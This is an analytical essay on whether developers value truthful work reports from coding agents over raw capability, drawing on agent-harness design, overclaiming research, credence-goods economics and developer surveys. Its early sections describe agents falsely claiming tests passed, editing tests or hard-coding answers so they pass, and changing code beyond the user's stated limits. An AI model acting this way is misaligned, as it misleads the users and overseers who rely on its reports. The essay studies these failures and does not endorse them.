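# Do users of coding agents value honest reporting over raw capability? The evidence

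## What honest reporting means for a coding agent, and what would show that users value it

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that plans, edits files and runs commands over several steps to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A user requests something in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works on it and then writes a short account of what it did. Earlier AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few lines, which the programmer could read before accepting them. An agent can change many files before anyone looks, so users depend much more on its account of the work.

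A coding agent's account of its work can be wrong. The agent may report a fix that does not work, or change more than the user asked. Users also care about other things, above all raw capability, meaning how often and how fast an agent completes tasks, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a score) or by users' own results. Everyone would like both, so the question is whether users would accept less capability in return for an account they can believe.

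### From the request to the final summary

A language model alone only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and permissions, where context means the text the model has to work from at a given moment. In the terms of Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the product's documentation, Claude Code is the harness and the Claude models do the reasoning inside it. A stricter definition, from de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, has four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach the outside world; management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. (Engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark, which is a different thing.)

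The steps between request and summary are simple enough to set out in full. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes them for OpenAI's product:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. General instructions, a list of tools, the rules on permissions and a note on the current folder all go in, followed by the user's request.
2. The model replies either with a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists files, or with a message for the user.
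3. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Hundreds of these rounds can fit into one turn.
4. When the model stops requesting tools and writes a message, the turn is over and control returns to the user. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

Nothing in this basic loop compares the closing message with the files on disk. The model generates the message from whatever the prompt contains, and the message ends the turn whether or not it is true. A harness can include a check. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, describes a command that lets the user set a finishing condition, after which a second model sends the agent back to work until the condition is met. The guide also includes a sample instruction file that forbids the agent to report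 a change to a web page as complete just because the edit succeeded. Ordinarily, though, the agent returns "something it believes works" and the user checks it by hand.

How much the user sees before that point depends on the settings. Claude Code's manual mode asks for approval before file edits and shell commands. Its auto mode, the default in recent versions, uses a classifier to block risky actions and rarely interrupts the user. A user in auto mode may see little between the request and the summary, and they use the summary to decide whether to accept the work, look closer or build the next request on top of it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that later agents also depend on such accounts when they resume a job from written records. If Claude Code passes part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its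 own context, the main agent gets back a summary without the helper's individual actions, so its report to the user may rely on the helper's account.

Users can check an agent's claims themselves. The harness usually keeps a session log, which records the user's messages and the agent's replies and actions. Claude Code writes this log to a plain text file on the user's machine. The user can also read the changed lines, or start the program and try it. These checks take time and effort, and an honest report is useful largely because it reduces how much of both the user needs to find out whether the agent's claim is true.

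### Bugs, false claims, cheated tests and overstepped scope

Honest reporting means that the agent accurately describes what it did and what state the work is in, including any failures and doubts. This is different from doing the work well, though the two are easy to confuse.

A developer who runs an online shop tells a coding agent, "Orders with a discount code get the wrong sales tax. Fix it, and leave the payment code alone." The project has a test, a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected answer. For a sample order, the test expects $8.40 of tax, but the faulty code produces $9.60.

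An agent can report accurately on work that contains a plain bug. Suppose the agent changes the formula, runs the tests, and reports that it changed the formula and that the existing tests pass. A week later, the tax comes out wrong on orders that also use a gift card, a case no test covered.

A *false success claim* is a statement by the agent that work is done, tested or working when it is not, or when the agent never checked. Here the agent changes the formula, the test program crashes before running any tests, and the agent writes "Fixed, all tests pass". Even if the new formula is correct, the agent has falsely told the developer that it passed the tests.

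*Test cheating* means making the tests pass without solving the problem. The agent might edit the test so that it expects $9.60, or add a line that returns $8.40 for that one sample order. "All tests pass" is then literally true, but it misleads the developer into thinking the problem is solved unless the agent also says what it did. If the agent does say so, its report is honest even though the work is bad.

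*Overstepped scope.* The agent fixes the tax calculation correctly, then also tidies up the payment code, and lists both changes in its summary. The summary is accurate, but the agent lacks scope discipline, which means doing what the user asked within the limits the user set, and no more. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which sorts failures in real sessions, distinguishes breaking a stated limit from doing extra work that nobody asked for or ruled out; scope discipline means avoiding both.

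An agent can fail at any one of honesty, capability and scope discipline while succeeding at the other two. It can also fall short of honest reporting without making a false statement. To test for this, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a set of files and used the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. When an agent had skipped some, they classified its final response by whether it admitted the gap, left the gap unmentioned, or claimed a complete review. Only the last is a false success claim, but a user who reads a review with an unmentioned gap will probably assume it was complete.

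### Why a false claim need not be a lie

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to mislead. People disagree about whether a language model can do that, but a user choosing between agents can mostly ignore the question, because agents also make false claims for more ordinary reasons.

One failure of honest reporting is to present an unchecked assumption as a result. In a session that Yang and colleagues describe, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine was discarding every block of database instructions that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had added the calls, as it said, but had only assumed that they would create the tables.

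One likely reason coding agents overstep their scope is that they lose the instructions that set it. When a conversation outgrows the model's context, Claude Code summarises it, and Anthropic's documentation warns that detailed instructions from early on may disappear. Training may also contribute. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its attempts, can favour completion over honesty.

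An engineer who has to repair the agent needs to know whether it guessed, forgot an instruction or did something closer to deceit, but the shop owner mostly does not. They read "fixed", put the change live and charged customers the wrong tax, and they lost the same hours whatever the cause. Intent could still matter indirectly, since an agent that hid what it had done would be harder to catch, and users would have to check everything else it reported more carefully.

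Researchers define misreporting by comparing claims with records, but their definitions differ. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, counts a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it; a failure in later testing does not count by itself. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish, but they do not count a claim as misreporting merely because a test is absent. A broader definition will tend to produce a higher rate of false reports, so comparing rates across studies requires some care.

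### Trust, satisfaction, demand and trade-off

Surveys of developers often merge several attitudes that can come apart.

Trust in accuracy is a developer's belief about how often the agent's output will be right. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, software engineering articles rarely define trust and tend to equate it with the likelihood of accepting generated content. But a developer who plans to test the code may accept it without trusting it at all.

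Satisfaction is how pleased the developer is with the agent overall, and it may come from speed or from relief at handing over dull work. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) asked experienced developers what they prioritised when working with agents, how suitable agents were for their latest task and how much they enjoyed the work compared with coding without agents. The survey asked these questions separately, and none of them required respondents to choose between one good thing and another.

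Demand for honesty means wanting truthful reports. If a survey asked, "Should an agent tell you when it has not run the tests?", almost everyone would probably say yes, because they could do so without giving anything up.

Willingness to give up capability for honesty is different, because the user loses something by saying yes. Suppose agent A completes 80 tasks out of 100 and reports success on all 100. Agent B completes 70 and names the 30 it failed. A developer who knows this and picks B has given up ten finished tasks for a report they can rely on. They could also accept a longer wait or a larger bill. Only this willingness is direct evidence of whether users value honest reporting *over* raw capability. It comes in degrees, since the same developer might still choose B if it completed 65 tasks but not if it completed 50.

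I don't think we can infer from users' other attitudes, particularly low trust, that they would trade capability for honesty. Two developers could distrust agents equally, and give the same answer to a question about trust, but value honesty differently. One may check everything regardless of what the agent's summary says, so a truthful summary saves them very little work. The other may be willing to give up a lot of capability for an agent whose reports they could rely on.

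### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish between stated preference, what people say they value when asked, and revealed preference, what their choices, use or spending suggest they value. Stated preferences are cheap to collect and can concern products that do not exist yet, but respondents lose nothing by giving a flattering or careless answer. Choosing requires people to give something up, but a choice usually has several possible reasons, and the observer has to work out which one led to it.

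Surveys measure stated preference. They can show which complaints and wishes are common. A survey could also include a direct choice between agents A and B, but respondents would give up nothing real by choosing.

Session logs record behaviour, including pushback (messages in which the user corrects the agent or objects to its work). They can show that users notice false claims and spend effort responding to them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses users who silently reject the output or repair the code by hand. Pushback against one agent also does not show whether the user would have preferred a less capable but more truthful one.

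Productivity trials randomly assign tasks to be done with or without an AI tool and compare the results. They can show whether the tool saves time, counting the time spent checking and fixing its work. They would measure the value of honesty only if the researchers also varied how truthfully the tool reported on its work.

In choice experiments, people pick between answers or products that differ in known ways, so these experiments can come closest to measuring the trade-off between honest reporting and capability. But the stakes are often small, and a participant who judges two answers in a few minutes may be unable to tell which one is honest.

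Market data (subscriptions, spending and switches between products) involve real money, but users' reasons are hardest to separate here because price, speed and features all change along with honesty. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, so even a switch between versions of one product is ambiguous. Greater capability can also reduce false reports without making an agent more honest. If an agent reports success every time, raising its completion rate from 80 to 95 tasks in 100 cuts its false claims from 20 to 5. A user who moves to that agent may want more finished work or fewer false reports, and sales figures can't distinguish between the two.

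Every measure of revealed preference is limited because people can only reward what they can observe. A user who never discovers that an agent's claim was false won't push back or cancel a subscription over it, and may well give the agent a good rating.

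## When an honest report is worth more than a higher success rate

Whether it is worth accepting fewer finished tasks in exchange for truthful reports depends mainly on how much harm an unnoticed failure does to the user and how long it takes to check the agent's work. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how these two factors interact.

### Two agents and 100 tasks

Two new agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A succeeds on 80, and in 18 of its 20 failures it tells the user the work is not done. Agent B succeeds on 90 but reports success on all 100.

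If the user knows a task failed, redoing it takes 1 hour. If the user accepts a failed task as done, finding the fault later, repairing whatever depended on it and redoing the task takes L hours in total. Checking a task takes v hours, and in this model a check always reveals whether the task succeeded.

Suppose the user believes every report. With agent A, the user then loses 18 hours to the failures it flagged and 2L to the two it didn't. With agent B, the user loses 10L. Agent A loses the user less time when 18 + 2L is less than 10L, or when L is more than 2.25 hours. So even though agent A fails twice as often, it is the better choice if an unnoticed failure takes up a little over twice as much time as a known one.

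A flag turns a loss of L hours into a loss of 1 hour, so it saves L − 1 hours, while an extra success saves all L. If L is 10, A's 18 flags save 162 hours and B's 10 extra successes save 100. If L is 2, the flags save 18 hours and the extra successes save 20, so B saves more time.

The result changes if the user checks every task, because no failure goes unnoticed. A then takes the user 100v + 20 hours and B takes 100v + 10, so B saves 10 hours however large L is. The user could skip checking the 18 tasks that A reported as failed, but B would still take less time unless each check took more than about 33 minutes.

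A sensible user might also believe A and check B. With L = 10, the user loses 38 hours by believing A and 10 + 100v hours by checking all of B's work, so B is better if each check takes less than 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes.

| What the user does (L = 10) | Hours lost with agent A | Hours lost with agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Believes every report | 38 | 100 |
| Checks every task, 6 minutes each | 30 | 20 |
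| Checks every task, 30 minutes each | 70 | 60 |

Using B and checking everything takes the least time overall if each check takes six minutes, but if each takes half an hour, using A and believing its reports is faster. The same developer could reasonably want B for a web page's layout, which takes a moment to look at, and A for a tax calculation that has to be right for every kind of order.

A higher L doesn't always favour the honest agent, because the two failures A leaves unflagged also waste more time. At L = 20, a user who believes A loses 58 hours, and checking B's work takes less time than that if each check takes less than about 29 minutes.

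### False alarms

So far, agent A has flagged only real failures. Suppose it also flags 10 of its 80 successes, and the user redoes those tasks without checking them first. That adds 10 hours. If the user believes both agents' reports, A now saves time over B only when L is above 3.5 hours. With L = 10, believing A's reports takes 48 hours in total, so checking B's work is faster if each check takes less than about 23 minutes, up from 17 without the false flags.

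The user could check each flagged task before redoing it. This saves time if a check takes less than about 21 minutes, but the user also has to check the 18 true alarms.

Too many false alarms could also lead the user to ignore the flags. All 20 of A's failures would then go unnoticed, and the total loss with A would be 20L, twice as much as with B. An agent that ended every report with "this may not work" would make no false success claims, but the user would have to check every task. Flags save time only if they separate failures from successes reasonably well.

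### Qualities that buyers learn late or never

The user in this model knows how often each agent's reports are true. A real buyer has to find this out, and some qualities of a product are much harder to judge than others. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before buying, from experience qualities, which the buyer can't. The style of a dress is a search quality, while the taste of a wine is an experience quality.

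*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, with repair services as a typical example. A car owner doesn't know what the car needs. After the repair, they can tell whether the car runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough, and perhaps not whether the mechanic did everything on the bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) separates three problems: undertreatment, where the repair is insufficient; overtreatment, where the mechanic does more than the car needed; and overcharging, where the customer pays for work the mechanic didn't do.

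A coding agent can leave the bug in place, rewrite code that nobody asked it to touch, or report a test run that never happened. These correspond only roughly to the three problems, because the mechanic profits from cheating, whereas the agent's false report need not benefit anyone. But the buyer has much the same difficulty detecting the problem.

Most of an agent's raw capability is an experience quality, since users soon learn how fast it is and whether its programs run. The truth of its reports is closer to a credence quality. As Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, some economists use that term for any quality that is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as whether a food is organic. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that users cannot directly observe whether an agent used the tools it says it used. Users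 of coding agents can often look in the session log, but that takes effort. For example, Agent B's claim of success is true 90 times out of 100, and in those 90 cases the finished work looks the same whether or not the agent checked anything first.

Hidden quality can hurt honest sellers as well as buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows this with used cars. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart and must offer one price for all of them. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality up to 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A car of that quality is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Buyers would overpay at every other price too, so no cars are sold.

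Coding agents are unlikely to reach that point, because vendors are identifiable and users come back every day. Akerlof's argument about who benefits from quality applies better to them. When buyers judge a product by its market's average, one seller's good quality mainly benefits sellers as a group. If developers assume that all coding agents overstate their success, a vendor that invests in more truthful reports will mostly improve the reputation of coding agents in general.

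Repeat business could fix this. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that sell the output of AI models and can spend money, unseen by the user, on verifying it. By a hallucination they mean a wrong answer or a false claim to have done something. A user who receives one notices it and leaves for good. A firm will therefore verify only if

cost of verifying ≤ δ × (reduction in the chance of a hallucination) × (value of keeping the customer)

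where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to future income. If δ is zero, no firm verifies anything. If the future matters enough for the market to work, verification rises with the share of users whom errors hurt most. In the paper's numerical example, these users gain 3 from a correct answer and lose 10 from a hallucination, while the others gain 1 and lose 1.5. Once the high-stakes users make up about a quarter of the market, firms also switch to a more expensive underlying model that hallucinates less.

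The result depends heavily on users noticing every hallucination. If they noticed only one in four and nothing else changed, the right-hand side of the inequality would be a quarter as large, and much less verification would be worth doing.

### Experiments with hidden quality

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested what restrains sellers in such a market. Their 936 participants, all students, traded for real money in groups of four buyers and four sellers over 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 points and solved only the small problem. The seller learned which problem the buyer had, then chose a treatment and charged one of two prices posted in advance.

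With no safeguards, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive one, and the market achieved only 18% of the possible gains from trade. The researchers then changed the rules:

- When sellers had to solve the buyer's problem (liability), the market achieved 84% of the possible gains.
- When sellers could charge only for the treatment they had actually provided (verifiability), it achieved 16%.
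- When buyers could choose among the sellers and recognise those they had dealt with before, but had no other protection, it achieved 14%. Trade nearly doubled, but undertreatment did not fall.

I expected competition and reputation to help more than that, as they did in earlier experiments on experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest the results differ because buyers in one of those experiments always detected cheating, while in theirs it could stay hidden. Half of the buyers had only a small problem, so a seller who always provided the cheap treatment would go undetected about half the time. Buyers did react to what they noticed. In the markets without liability, choice or reputation, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a sufficient treatment, compared with 32% after undertreatment. When buyers could choose a seller, they mostly picked the one with the lowest price for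 the expensive treatment, even if they could recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

Laboratory games with students differ greatly from software subscriptions, but later research gives little reason to expect more from reputation. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews fifteen years of research, finds no systematic effect of reputation on fraud, and calls the effect of competition "at best ambiguous". In one study it describes, undercover customers told car mechanics either that they were new in town and looking for a reliable garage, or that they were about to leave town. Mechanics charged the potential regulars about 37% less for the diagnosis, but there was no evidence that the repairs were more honest.

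Buyers seem more willing to reward good intentions when they can see them before choosing. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested this in experimental markets for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after purchase. Human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, and many chose to put the joint gain of buyer and seller ahead of their own profit. When buyers could see the objective, these experts took business from the self-interested ones, and market efficiency rose strongly. When buyers couldn't see it, the efficiency gain disappeared. However, the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosures were true, and Erlei notes that in a real market, regulation may be necessary before buyers can rely on them.

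### Four conditions for a market to reward honesty

A vendor loses business over a false report only if the user notices it, blames the product, has a more honest alternative of similar capability, and has a say in the purchase. If each condition held half the time, independently of the others, only one false report in sixteen would put a sale at risk.

Whether users notice an inaccurate report depends partly on how often they check the work and partly on how obvious the failure is. The most expensive failures may be the least obvious. A wrong tax calculation discovered after six months costs far more than a page that won't load, but by then few people will remember what the agent said about it.

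Even when a failure is obvious, it can be hard to know what to blame. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that a failed treatment doesn't prove undertreatment, since a repaired car can break down again for some other reason. A developer may likewise blame a vague request, old code or a colleague's later change. Or they may blame the agent for the bug without thinking about its report. If so, they will probably look for a more capable agent, and the market will reward capability.

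We can use the cost model to work out how close to B in capability the honest agent, A, has to be. If A flags nine failures in ten and L is 10, the user loses an average of 1.9 hours each time A fails. If the user would otherwise believe all of B's reports and lose 100 hours, A could fail on 52 tasks and still be the better choice. If the user can check B's work in 18 minutes a task, they lose 40 hours with B, and A can fail on no more than 21 tasks. The user also has to find the honest agent, and trying out several takes time. In one laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, the option of a second opinion reduced overtreatment, but it made the market significantly more efficient only when second opinions were cheap.

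The person who reads a coding agent's reports is often not the one who pays for it, so it matters whether that person has a say in the purchase. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment in which computer repair shops charged about €70 on average, and over 80% more when they learned that an insurer would cover the bill. In another, taxi drivers in Athens overcharged 37% of passengers who mentioned that they would be reimbursed, against 20% of the others. Those customers could choose another shop or taxi next time, but a developer whose employer chooses the coding agent may lose hours to its false reports and be unable to switch.

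## Large surveys of developers' use of AI and trust in it

Developers used AI more every year from 2023 to 2025, but by 2025 the best-known survey of programmers found that fewer of them trusted AI output. This could mean that developers don't care much whether their tools are truthful, but that depends on what the surveys asked and why people keep using tools they doubt.

### Use and trust up to 2025

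Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011. According to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023 and 62% in 2024. The 2025 survey drew about 49,000 responses, though only around 33,000 people answered each of the main questions about AI. The headline figure in Stack Overflow (2025) is that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. About 79% already used them, and 47% did so daily.

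Of the respondents, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output (3.1% highly and 29.6% somewhat), while 46% distrusted it. A year earlier, 43% had trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), and 31% had distrusted it, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

Other accounts, including *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026), report that trust fell from 40% to 29%. The 29% probably doesn't come from a different question, because the survey's AI section had only one question about how far people trust AI output. It fits the share who answered "somewhat trust" alone, with the decimal dropped, but this explanation is a guess from the arithmetic. The 33% is the better figure because it covers everyone who chose a trusting answer. By either account, trust fell by ten or eleven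 points.

These percentages include people who don't use AI. The trust question had 33,244 answers and the use question had 33,662, of which more than a fifth came from non-users, so the trust question can't have gone to users alone. Between about 24% of all respondents (if every non-user distrusted AI output) and 46% (if no non-user did) were using tools they distrusted. That is between 31% and 58% of users, so developers who distrust the AI they use may or may not be a majority of users.

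It is also unclear how much any of this has to do with honest reporting. Only 31% of respondents used AI agents at work in 2025, so many of the others probably had chatbots and code suggestions in mind. From a list of frustrations, respondents most often selected "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" (66%), followed by the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code (45%). Almost-right code is a failure of capability, and involves dishonest reporting only if the tool also claims that the code works. The list had no option about false claims, although respondents could write in their own answer.

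On a question closer to honest reporting, some 87% agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of the information AI agents provide. That information includes an agent's reports on its own work, but also such things as explanations of how a database works. Most of the respondents also weren't using agents at work.

### New questions in 2026

Stack Overflow collected 30,903 responses between 23 June and 5 August 2026 and published the results on 6 October. It asked again about trust, this time in "the output from AI tools or AI agents", and offered new answer options. The percentages are based on the 14,304 people who answered this question (Stack Overflow, 2026).

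| Answer chosen in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers and reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because in 2025 people placed themselves on a scale from high trust to high distrust, whereas most of the 2026 answers come with a condition. A developer who doubts everything an AI tool produces, and therefore checks it all, could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without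 changing their mind. The 31% also differs from the 2025 figure for all respondents, which was 33%. It matches the figure for developers with more than ten years' experience, perhaps by coincidence.

Stack Overflow also seems to have put its 2026 question about trust only to people who use AI, which it hadn't done the year before. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that 17,464 people answered that year's question about use, and that 65.9% of them used coding assistants or agents. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% used no AI tools at all. That leaves about 14,460 AI users, very close to the number who answered the question about trust.

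The same problem affects the question of whether people view the use of AI tools favourably. The favourable share was 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026, but the 14,428 people behind the 2026 figure again appear to be users only. If none of the roughly 3,000 non-users would have answered favourably, the share for everyone would have been 51%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the share for everyone could have fallen even though the reported figure rose slightly.

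Even the figures for use are hard to compare across years, because Stack Overflow changed its survey questions in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow asked until 2025 about AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they used. It also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so anyone comparing professionals across years has to use, for 2026, people who write code as a primary part of their job.

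On its own, the 2026 question is more informative than the old one because it shows both how many people trust AI and when they do. But respondents could choose only one answer, and the answers overlap. Some of the 48% may well use AI for important decisions when they can check the result, so the 6.6% can't be taken as the share of all respondents who use it for such decisions. Stack Overflow also describes the 48% as trusting AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks, but "low-risk" comes from a separate answer that another 16% chose.

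A developer who trusts output when it is easy to verify cares whether the output is right. But this survey answer doesn't show whether they check the output using the agent's report or by reading the code directly.

### Source attribution and reasons for recommending a technology

The 2026 survey also asked how important it is for AI to cite its sources. Of 13,945 people, 52.1% answered "very important" and 26.5% "important", a total of 78.7%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives a figure of 93%, which also includes those who answered "somewhat important".

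This may be the survey's best evidence that developers want transparency, since source attribution is one kind. It isn't the same as honest reporting, because a citation can show which manual page a command came from but not whether the agent ran the command. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing this answer.

Evidence on what developers do about sources is limited. About 16% were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where AI answers came from, a smaller share than the year before. This is far below 78.7%, but the gap is not very informative because developers can check sources in many other places. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey about learning, in which only 1% used AI alone and 58% used it with technical documentation.

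The Japanese news site @IT reports in *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) that 17% of respondents named reliability, performance and stability as a reason for recommending a technology, 16% named productivity or saved time, and 2% named AI features. This is weak evidence about whether users of coding agents value honest reporting over capability, because the question concerned technologies in general, such as databases and programming languages. A reliable database is one that keeps running and doesn't lose data, which has little to do with honest reporting. The first answer also includes performance, which for a coding agent would be part of raw capability, and the difference between 17% and 16% is too small to matter much.

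### Review, speed and trust in other surveys

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, summarises the results. Among developers who use AI regularly, 76% reported faster coding and 73% reported higher productivity overall. However, 58% said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code and other output, 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it, and 38% said they had trouble getting the result they expected.

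If these percentages all describe the same group, at least 34% of it reported both faster coding and more reviewing. Both can be true. For example, someone who used to spend six hours writing code and one hour reviewing it might now spend two hours on each. But the percentages are shares of people, not hours, so they can't show whether the time saved exceeds the time added. They are also based on developers' impressions, and people can misjudge how long their work takes.

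Some of the extra reviewing would be needed even if agents reported honestly. Agents produce more code, so there is more to read, and a careful team would review an honest colleague's code as well. JetBrains' figures show that the burden of verification is widespread, but they don't measure how much of it a more truthful agent would remove.

The other large survey is by DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and release software. Its 2025 edition covered nearly 5,000 professionals. TechTarget (2025) reports that use of AI among respondents rose from 76% to 90% in a year, while the share who trusted it only "a little" or "not at all" fell from 39.2% to 30%. In Stack Overflow's survey, by contrast, distrust rose from 31% to 46% over the same year.

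TechTarget gives a second pair of figures, in which the share trusting AI at least "somewhat" fell from 87.9% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. Its two figures for 2024 add up to 127%, so they can't be shares of the same answers, and the 87.9% can't be compared directly with the 70%. The two figures for 2025 add up to 100%. Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report* (2025) puts 24% of respondents at the higher levels of trust, which leaves 46% who trusted AI "somewhat".

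Different scales may explain part of the disagreement. DORA's scale runs from no trust to a great deal, while Stack Overflow's 2025 scale ran from trust to active distrust, so a cautious developer could count as trusting on the first and distrusting on the second. But this would affect the levels of trust more than the direction of change, and the samples also differ. The disagreement matters a good deal for the inference about indifference, because half of its premise is that trust is falling, and one of the two surveys contradicts that.

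DORA (2025) also lists loss of skills, loss of jobs and malicious use, alongside wrong code, as barriers to trust. A developer who worries about being replaced may therefore report little trust in AI even if they find its output accurate.

### Who answered and who asked

All of these percentages describe people who chose to take part. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, and Our World in Data warns that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. This could matter more now, since 64% of respondents in 2026 were visiting Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who have replaced the site with an AI tool altogether may never see the invitation, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest and most satisfied users of AI.

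JetBrains reports higher use than Stack Overflow. It found that 90% of professional developers were using coding agents at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). Stack Overflow's figure for coding assistants or agents, from almost the same months, was 65.9%. Definitions explain some of the gap, since JetBrains counted only professionals. The 2025 edition of JetBrains' survey, *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), weighted responses by region, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products, but still warned that JetBrains customers may have been more likely to respond. Even a sample of thirty thousand volunteers makes the estimate more precise without removing this kind of bias.

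The organisations that run the surveys also have a commercial interest in the results. Stack Overflow licenses its archive of programmers' answers to AI developers as "verified" knowledge that improves AI's performance and trustworthiness, and it sells companies a product for managing their internal knowledge. A finding that developers distrust AI and want it to cite sources suits both businesses. In McKinsey's interview *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive cites the survey's figures on trust and argues that the value of AI tools depends on the quality of the information they work from. Google and JetBrains both sell AI tools for programmers, so they benefit more from findings of widespread use and higher productivity.

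None of this makes the answers false. Stack Overflow also deserves credit for publishing the counts that let readers see its comparison was bad. Commercial interest more likely affects which questions a company asks and which results it headlines. In 2025 Stack Overflow announced that trust was at an "all time low", although it had only asked about AI since 2023, and a year later it announced a huge increase.

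### Does using a distrusted tool show indifference?

If trust did fall between 2024 and 2025 while use rose, we would expect that pattern from developers who were indifferent to honesty, but also from several other kinds of developer.

*Users check the work.* People who verify everything don't need to trust the tool, and the 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify it fit this description. But many developers seem to check less than their distrust would suggest. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 developers and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Only 48% fully agreed that they always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history), according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* (2026). The other 52% aren't all careless, since someone who checks nine times in ten might not fully agree that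 they "always" check, but checking still explains only part of the pattern. Skipping a check doesn't prove indifference either, because checking a throwaway script may be more trouble than the mistake it would catch.

Some developers may use AI because their employers require it, in which case their use reveals nothing about their preferences. The large surveys offer little direct evidence of such requirements. Two thirds of the developers in JetBrains' survey reported that most of the people who write code in their organisation already use AI tools, which could reflect pressure, free choice or both. One engineer in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) feels pressure from the industry and not from his manager. Some employers restrict use instead, and in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28% agreed that strict company rules kept them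 from using AI agents. Required use is plausible for some developers, but these figures don't show how many.

*The tool is worth using despite its errors.* This reading has the most support, although all of it is self-reported. Besides JetBrains' 76%, more than 80% of DORA's respondents believed that AI had made them more productive, according to Google Cloud (2025). High use combined with limited trust, which Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) calls a "trust and productivity paradox", is not paradoxical if the tool's mistakes, though frequent, are easy enough to find and fix.

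There is also weak evidence that trust affects use. In Stack Overflow's survey about learning, 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust as a barrier, compared with 38% of daily users. Doubt may make people use AI less, or people may come to trust a tool as they get used to it.

Finally, developers' continued use of a tool they distrust can show that they don't care about honesty only if they have a more honest tool to switch to. If they don't, it shows only that they prefer the distrusted tool to having none.

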